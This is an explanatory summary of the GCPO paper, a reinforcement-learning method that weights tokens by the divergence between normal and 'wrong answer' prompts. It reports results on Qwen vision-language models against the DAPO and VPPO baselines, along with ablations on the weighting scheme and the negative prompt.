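*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* concentrates the credit on tokens where two prompts lead to different predictions. Its algorithm, GCPO, has five steps for reasoning tasks:

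1. Sample a group of answers to a question without guidance.
2. Check each answer and compute its advantage.
3. Run the model over each answer twice, once with the original question and once with an added instruction to give a wrong answer. At each token, compute the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second.
4. Give each token a weight equal to the share of tokens in the same answer that have a lower divergence.
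5. Multiply the answer's advantage by each token's weight, and update the model.

If two of eight answers are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. In a correct answer, a token with a higher divergence than 90% of the others gets 1.56, while one with a higher divergence than only 10% gets 0.17. The divergence determines only how much a token counts, and the reward determines whether training makes the token more or less likely.

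The extra runs in step 3 take less time than guided generation because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The trained model then needs only one run per token. Unlike distillation, this method doesn't build a guidance strength into the model, because none of these steps use γ.

The researchers trained two vision-language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on questions that require reasoning about images. DAPO is a more stable variant of GRPO, and VPPO gives credit only to the 40% of tokens that depend most on the image. The table shows percentage accuracy.

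| Test | Qwen2.5-VL, DAPO | Qwen2.5-VL, VPPO | Qwen2.5-VL, GCPO | Qwen3-VL, DAPO | Qwen3-VL, VPPO | Qwen3-VL, GCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 68.3 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| MathVision | 30.5 | 33.3 | 31.6 | 44.4 | 55.9 | 56.9 |
| MM12K | 82.1 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 75.1 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| LogicVista | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 35.9 | 37.9 | 39.3 | 50.5 | 52.4 | 55.3 |

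GCPO beat DAPO on every test, by an average of 2.4 points on the older model and 6.8 on the newer one. Its average lead over VPPO was only 0.4 and 1.1 points, and it lost to VPPO on one test. The researchers took the VPPO scores and the older model's DAPO scores from an earlier paper, and they give no confidence intervals, so the small leads over VPPO could easily be due to chance.

Ranking the tokens in step 4 mattered more than the exact measure of divergence. Scaling the weights between the lowest and highest divergence instead cut accuracy on MM12K from 83.1% to 62.5%. Accuracy probably fell because the first token of an answer often has a very large divergence, which pushes nearly all the other weights towards zero under this scaling.

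Accuracy also depended on the negative prompt. With an empty prompt in the second run, accuracy on MM12K was 76.9%, about 5 points below DAPO, which treats all tokens alike. With the generic instruction "Answer the question", it was 82.3%, about the same as DAPO. With an empty prompt, the divergences between the two runs may reflect the missing question more than which tokens matter to the answer.
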